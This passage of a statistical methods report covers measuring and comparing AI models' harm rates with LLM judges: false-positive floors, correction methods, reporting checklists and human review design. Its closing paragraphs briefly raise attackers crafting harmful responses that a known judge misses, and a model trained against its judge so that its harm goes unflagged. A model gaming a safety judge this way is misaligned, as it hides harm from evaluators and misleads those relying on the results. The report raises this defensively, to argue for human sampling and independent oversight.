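Chen and colleagues give variance formulas for these methods and for maximum likelihood, which finds the values of the harm rate, sensitivity and f that make the observed labels most probable. They prove that PPI has a smaller variance than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. The next table applies their formulas to model B, with judge labels for 100,000 outputs and both kinds of label for another 10,000 chosen at random.

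| Method | Standard error, judge with f = 1% (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.118 |
| PPI | 0.105 |
| Human labels only | 0.032 |
| PPI++ | 0.031 |
| Maximum likelihood | 0.031 |

The first two methods give estimates more than three times as uncertain as counting the harmful outputs that people found. PPI++ is slightly more precise than counting because its best λ is 0.075, which gives the judge's labels almost no weight. With f = 0.01%, the best λ is about 0.82 and the standard error falls to 0.016 points. Without the judge, people would have to label nearly 38,000 outputs to get the same precision.

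People labeling 10,000 outputs from each model should find about 100 harmful ones from model A and ten from model B. The 95% interval for the ratio would be wide, from about 5 to 19, but it would have an upper limit, unlike the Rogan–Gladen interval based on 10,000 harmless calibration outputs.

PPI can also give negative estimates when the harm rate is near zero. If people find no harmful outputs in the sample, PPI++'s best estimate of λ is zero, so both the estimated harm rate and its standard error are zero. An evaluator would have to use the 3/n limit instead.

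Both methods need human labels from every model. Sharing one model's labels across models doesn't remove this need. Fiedler shows that with shared labels, PPI++ is unbiased only if λ = 1/(Se − f), in which case it gives the same estimate as the Rogan–Gladen correction and relies on the same assumption of equal error rates.

Shen, Balashankar and colleagues (2026), in *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges*, modify maximum likelihood by restricting each of the judge's error rates to its 75% credible interval, estimated from the human-labelled sample. The restriction introduces some bias but reduces the variance, and they report a mean squared error up to about 9% lower than other methods that don't subdivide the data. A version that fits separate error rates for outputs on which the judge is more or less confident did up to about 30% better than the strongest alternative. This version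 suits harm judges whose false positives are concentrated on certain requests.

Restricting f, the judge's false positive rate, to this interval could make estimates of rare harm too low. If a judge makes no false positives on 500 harmless outputs, a 75% interval with equal tails runs from about 0.03% to 0.4%. If the true f is 0.01%, the method would overestimate it by at least 0.02 percentage points, which is enough to turn a true harm rate of 0.01% into an estimate of zero.

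### Testing a limit

*Noisy but Valid*, from the 2026 International Conference on Learning Representations, presents a test for a simpler question, whether a model's failure rate is below a chosen limit L. The test converts L into an observed rate and then lowers that threshold to allow for uncertainty. To keep the chance of approving an unsafe model at 5%, the threshold is

f + (Se − f)·L − 1.645·√V,

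where V is the sum in the square brackets of the variance formula above, calculated at π = L. The model passes if the judge flags a smaller share of its outputs than this. The test assumes that the judge flags harmful outputs more often than harmless ones, and that its error rates are the same in the calibration and test data.

With a limit of 0.1% and the judge with f = 1%, the threshold is about 0.92% if V comes from 100,000 test outputs, 10,000 harmless calibration outputs and 100 harmful ones. This is below the judge's 1% false-positive rate, so a model that never produced a harmful output would pass only about one time in five. People could approve the same model by reading 3,000 of its outputs and finding nothing harmful.

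With f = 0.01%, the threshold is 0.076%. A harmless model would have an expected observed rate of 0.01%, so it would almost always pass. The test therefore remains cautious near zero, but with a poor judge it rejects most safe models.

The test's developers acknowledge that it loses a lot of statistical power because the judge's error rates are uncertain. They call the difference in power between their test and one that knows those rates exactly the "Oracle Gap". Tests based on PPI are often more powerful, but they don't show which of the judge's errors is responsible for a failure. One of the paper's main illustrations uses 100 human labels and a failure limit of 25%, where a judge's false positives matter far less than they do at 0.1%.

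Two tests against limits can establish a minimum for the ratio between two models' harm rates, though they don't estimate the ratio itself. If one test shows that model B's harm rate is below 0.2%, and a reversed version shows that model A's is above 0.8%, then A's rate is more than four times B's. If each test has a 5% risk of error, the risk that this conclusion is wrong is at most 10%.

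## What a report must state before a ratio can be interpreted

Correcting a ratio requires human labels, which usually only the evaluator has. A reader given only two percentages, or a single multiple, can't tell how much of either rate came from false positives. A report comparing two models' harm rates should therefore include at least the following.

| What to report | What a reader cannot work out without it |
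|---|---|
| Outputs and flags for each model, as counts | How much of the gap could be chance |
| The judge's version, prompt and flagging threshold | Whether both models faced the same judge, and whether error rates from another study might apply |
| Sensitivity and f with the counts behind them, measured on outputs like those compared | How high the floor is, and how precisely anyone knows it |
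| Flags that people confirmed as harmful, for each model | How far false positives shrank the ratio |
| Corrected harm rates | Whether the ratio comes from flags or from actual harm |
| The difference as well as the ratio | How much harm a switch of models would prevent |
| An interval that includes the judge's errors | Whether the data would also fit a ratio of three, or of a hundred |

Counts are better than percentages because they let a reader redo the arithmetic. *SARSteer* gives its judge's false-negative rate as 3 in 500, dividing the missed harmful responses by all responses instead of by the harmful ones. But the paper also prints all four counts in the confusion matrix, so a reader can divide by the 186 harmful responses and get 1.6%.

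Counts also let readers tell whether a raw rate is too high or too low. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, the judge missed 26 harmful responses and wrongly flagged ten harmless ones, so the paper describes its rates as conservative lower bounds. The misses outnumbered the false flags because most of the checked responses were harmful. The judge got about 13% of both the harmful and the harmless responses wrong, so it would overstate the rate of any model that gave harmful responses less than about half the time.

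A report should state which model was the judge and what its prompt contained, because both can make the judge agree with people more than it would in other settings. In *Adversarial Pragmatics for AI Safety Evaluation* (2026), a language model judged 54 outputs from three models. The judge was one of those three models, so it graded 18 of its own outputs, and its prompt included the behaviour expected in each case. The paper discloses both facts and concludes that its results support checking judges before use, but do not support using this particular judge.

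Error rates from a mixed sample may not apply to each type of harm. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) checked its judge against human labels on 200 responses, and warns that most of its benchmark's categories had too few of these responses for reliable estimates. If a category had 20 harmless responses and the judge got them all right, the false positive rate f could still be as high as 14%. The study also used a second automated method, but treats agreement between that method and the judge as weaker evidence than human validation.

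### One claim, written twice

Suppose a developer announces that "model B is ten times safer than model A". The harm rates could be 50% and 5%, or 0.1% and 0.01%. The developer might have compared raw flags or confirmed harm, and model B might have had a thousand flags or one.

Here is the same claim as a full statement, using the judge with f = 1% from the earlier example.

> Each model answered the same 100,000 prompts once. Judge X, version 2.1, scored every response from 0 to 10 using the prompt in the appendix, and flagged those that scored 7 or more. It flagged 1,890 responses from model A and 1,089 from model B. Reviewers who did not know which model wrote each response read all the flagged responses and confirmed that 900 from A and 90 from B were harmful. They also read 3,000 random unflagged responses from each model, and found three harmful ones from A and none from B. The judge's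 false-positive rate was 1.0% on both models (990 of about 99,000 harmless responses from A, and 999 of about 99,900 from B). Its sensitivity was about 90% on A (95% interval 76% to 98%) and at least 48% on B. If sensitivity was 90% on both, the harm rates were 1.0% and 0.1%, a difference of 0.9 percentage points and a ratio of 10 (95% interval 8 to 12). Without assuming equal sensitivity, the data support a ratio of at least about 4.8.

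The last figure allows for harm that the judge missed. Finding no harm in 3,000 unflagged responses is consistent with a harm rate of up to 0.1% among all unflagged responses, so the judge could have missed 99 of model B's harmful responses, which would bring B's total to 189. If it missed none of A's, the ratio would be 900 / 189, or 4.8.

A reader of the full statement can answer questions that the developer did not address.

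| Question | Calculation | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| What ratio did the raw flags give? | 1,890 / 1,089 | 1.74 |
| How many of model B's flags were right? | 90 / 1,089 | 8.3% |
| How high could model B's harm rate be? | (90 + 99) / 100,000 | 0.19% |
| What if the judge caught 90% of A's harm but only 60% of B's? | (900 / 0.9) / (90 / 0.6) | ratio of 6.7 |
| How much harm would a switch to B prevent, per million responses? | 0.9% × 1,000,000 | 9,000 |

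The reader can also see that f differed between the two models by at most about 0.1 percentage points, which the short claim would have left as an unstated assumption. The last two rows still depend on judgment, because the 60% sensitivity is an unmeasured assumption and the number of harmful responses prevented applies only to prompts like those in the test.

### When to state a ratio

A report can state a ratio if the 95% interval for the safer model's corrected rate stays well above zero. If reviewers confirmed 900 flags from model A and ten from model B, the ratio would be 90, with an interval from about 50 to 190. If they confirmed only two from B, the ratio would be 450, with an interval from about 125 to 3,700. If one of those two was confirmed by mistake, the ratio should have been 900. About ten confirmed flags from the safer model is a sensible minimum.

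If the safer model's rate is not clearly above zero, the report should give only a lower bound. Suppose reviewers confirm 15 flags from an older model and none from its successor, after tests of equal size. If the true ratio is R and the judge is equally sensitive to both models' harm, each confirmed flag has a probability of R / (R + 1) of coming from the older model. The probability that all 15 do is

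(R / (R + 1))^15,

which is below 5% for any R under 4.5. The report can say that the older model's harm rate is at least 4.5 times as high, but it can't give an upper limit. The same rule applies to a rate corrected with a calibration set if its interval includes zero.

A report should not give a ratio if the judge's false positive rate f is unknown and the observed rates are of the same order as a plausible f. The published jailbreak judges had false positive rates from 0.06% to 38%, so this rule applies to almost any low harm rate unless the judge has been checked on similar outputs. A lower bound on the ratio isn't safe either, because it assumes that f is the same for both models, which nobody has checked. The report can still publish the flag counts, as long as it calls them flags and not harmful outputs.

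The rule is less strict when harm is common. If the observed rates are 60% and 20% and there is good reason to think f is below 2% on both models, correcting for false positives moves the ratio from 3.0 to at most 3.2. When a judge does badly on a check, Fiedler similarly advises the evaluator to weaken the claim rather than look for the correction method that gives the most favourable result.

### Which outputs people should read

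Reviewers should read every flagged output if they can, because this gives the judge's precision and a close estimate of its false positive rate, f, for each model. The estimate is close because nearly all unflagged outputs are harmless when harm is rare, so the number of harmless outputs is known almost exactly. If there are too many flagged outputs to read, reviewers can read all of the safer model's and a random share of the other model's, as long as the report gives the size of that share.

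Reviewers also need a random sample of each model's unflagged outputs, to catch harm that the judge missed. They should see these mixed in with the flagged outputs, without the judge's labels. Otherwise they may expect every flagged output to be harmful and every unflagged one to be harmless.

The unflagged sample is the weakest part of the plan. In the full statement, a sample of 3,000 unflagged outputs from model B could not rule out as many as 99 missed cases, more than the 90 that reviewers had confirmed. To show that the judge had missed no more than ten, reviewers would have to read about 30,000 unflagged outputs and find no harmful ones. An evaluator can learn more from each label by sampling riskier outputs more often and then correcting for the unequal sampling rates.

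### How Pinterest samples rare violations

Dobi and colleagues describe such a design at Pinterest. The company measures the share of views on its platform that go to posts that violate a policy. Each day, its system samples posts with probability proportional to their number of views multiplied by a risk score from an existing safety model. A language model then labels each sampled post using the written policy.

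The sample overrepresents risky posts, so the system divides each post's contribution by its probability of selection. A post that was ten times as likely to be chosen as another with the same number of views counts a tenth as much. The risk score affects which posts the language model reads, but it is never used as a label. A poor score makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

In three policy areas, Dobi and colleagues found that using the risk score made positive labels 6.0, 10.8 and 11.4 times as common in the sample as selecting by views alone. With 10,000 to 100,000 labels a day, the system can usually detect week-to-week changes of 5% to 6.5% in the measured rate.

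The language model's false positives also set a floor on the measured rate. The paper uses the same observed-rate equation as this report, and choosing riskier posts doesn't remove the false-positive rate, f, from it. Suppose that 0.1% of views go to violating posts, that the labeller has f = 0.1% and a sensitivity of 0.9, and that its errors are unrelated to the risk score. If the score makes violations ten times as common in a sample of 100,000 posts, the labeller will correctly flag 900 and wrongly flag about 99, for a precision of about 90% within the sample. The false flags fall mostly on ordinary posts, which count about ten times as much in the estimate as the riskier ones, so after weighting, more than half of the measured rate of 0.19% is false. An evaluator who estimates precision from such a sample must use the same weights.

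This floor would also make changes harder to see. With the same error rates, halving the true rate would lower the measured rate by only 24%, and a 6% change in the measured rate would mean the true rate had changed by nearly 13%. The reported gains from the risk score are also ratios of positive labels, so false positives would shrink them too. If f were 0.1% at every risk score, a true 20-fold gain would appear as a tenfold one.

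Pinterest reports the uncorrected rate unless f reaches about a tenth of that rate, or the gap between the language model's labels and human labels approaches the smallest change the system is meant to detect. To estimate f, people check a random subsample drawn the same way as the main sample. When the rate jumps, the system relabels the same posts, and experts check the posts that most affect the estimate before anyone treats the rise as real.

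An outsider can't repeat the correction, because Pinterest keeps its absolute rates confidential. Dobi and colleagues report that the language model's accuracy was within about 3.2% of human reviewers', but accuracy doesn't determine f, so the actual floor could be much lower than in these examples, or higher.

An evaluator could use the same design for unflagged outputs, with scores from a second judge. If sampling by those scores made missed harm ten times as common in the sample, an evaluator who labeled 3,000 outputs from each model would find about 30 missed cases from model A instead of three, and about three from model B instead of probably none. But a harmful output with a very low score would get so much weight that it could dominate the estimate.

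### What current guidance asks for

Published guidance recommends many of these items, but mostly for other kinds of test. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) is a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union. It recommends that evaluators use the same graders and criteria for every model, check judges against human labels on a representative sample, report uncertainty and log the judge's decisions. It does not call for publishing the judge's sensitivity or false-positive rate.

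The guide mainly covers tests of what models can do. It excludes tests of safeguards, such as whether a model refuses harmful requests, and tests of how likely a model is to behave in a certain way. Most comparisons of harm rates are one of these two excluded types. The guide also doesn't cover how to interpret results.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post from Canada's innovation department (ISED), asks evaluators to disclose the judge's prompt and model version and the extent to which people audited its labels. It warns that a judge can make systematic mistakes when counting refusals. It also recommends confidence intervals for almost all evaluations. In its example, a model gets 83 of 100 questions right, and the interval of 74% to 89% doesn't account for grading errors.

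In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) propose a checklist, developed with 23 experts, for developers' reports on dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. The checklist covers the number of test items, the model that did the grading, how closely human graders agreed, and a measure of uncertainty. It also covers whether the developer compared the automated judge with people or other graders. A developer could report whether it made this comparison without giving the judge's false-positive or false-negative rate.

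US guidance is still developing. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* presents a January 2026 draft with a section on analysing and reporting results, and says guidelines for other types of evaluation should follow. In a separate publication, CAISI uses results from 22 language models on three benchmarks to demonstrate a statistical model that often measures uncertainty more precisely. Those benchmarks have answer keys, so a judge's false positives matter much less there than in a test of harmful outputs.

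Fiedler's seven-point checklist is the closest match to the list above. It includes the judge's sensitivity and specificity with intervals, the size of the calibration set, whether the models share that set, and which sources of error the reported intervals cover. For comparisons, it also includes the difference in Se − f between the models. But Fiedler wrote it for scores such as accuracy, and it omits confirmed flags, which are the most useful addition when harm is rare.

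### Expert labels, human mistakes and gaming

A second language model can't simply replace expert labelers, even if expert labels seem to cost too much. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, Paine and colleagues, 2026) describes experts as costly and limited in capacity, but it also reports that language models performed only about as well as a single non-expert reviewer and not as well as experts.

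The plan in the full statement needs 8,979 human labels, or about 300 hours at two minutes each, compared with nearly 6,700 hours for all 200,000 outputs. A better judge, with f = 0.01%, would flag only about 1,010 outputs from the two models, which reviewers could read in 34 hours. A developer that can't do even this much labeling can still publish its flag counts without the ratio.

To save expert time, Pinterest has experts label only a small reference set, which it uses to test all its other labellers. Such a set is useful for choosing a judge, but it gives a poor estimate of the judge's f. Tian and colleagues deliberately include rare content and difficult cases, and their adult-content set has similar numbers of violating and harmless posts. A judge will probably make more mistakes on these harmless posts than on ordinary ones.

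Human reviewers also make mistakes. The two experts in *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* had a Cohen's kappa of 0.69, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. But reviewers who read only flagged outputs see far fewer harmless ones, so they have fewer chances to make false positives. If they wrongly confirmed 2% of the false flags in the example, they would add about 20 to each model's count, and the ratio would fall from 10 to 8.4. If they instead labelled all 100,000 outputs from each model and wrongly marked 2% of the harmless ones as harmful, they would add about 2,000 to each count, and the ratio would fall to 1.4.

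Reviewers may make more mistakes on flagged outputs, since many of these look harmful. If they wrongly confirmed 10% of the false flags, the ratio would be 5.3. A report should therefore state how often reviewers disagreed and how they settled it. Asking reviewers how confident they are may not help, because the annotator in *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* was highly confident about 199 of 200 labels. High agreement isn't enough either, because reviewers can agree and still all misunderstand the policy, as Tian and colleagues point out. An expert should therefore check some of the labels on which reviewers agree.

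Reviewers should also not know which model produced the output they are reading. In *SARSteer*, the annotators could not see which model had produced a response, whether that model had the new defence, or how the judge had labelled the response. This prevents them from favouring a model they expect to be safer.

The remaining objection is that attackers could use the judge's prompt and threshold to find harmful responses that the judge would not flag. Most of the list carries no such risk, because attackers cannot learn how the judge decides from the numbers of outputs, flags and confirmed flags. McCaslin and colleagues recommend giving sensitive details to an independent third party, such as a government AI safety institute, and including a statement from that party in the report. ISED similarly distinguishes between what evaluators should tell the public, trusted bodies and the developer.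 A third party could confirm that the same judge scored both models and that its error rates were measured with the same prompt and threshold.

Even if the prompt were secret, a developer could train a model against its own judge. If model B learned to write harmful responses that the judge misses, the measured ratio would be larger than the true one, and only the unflagged sample could reveal this.
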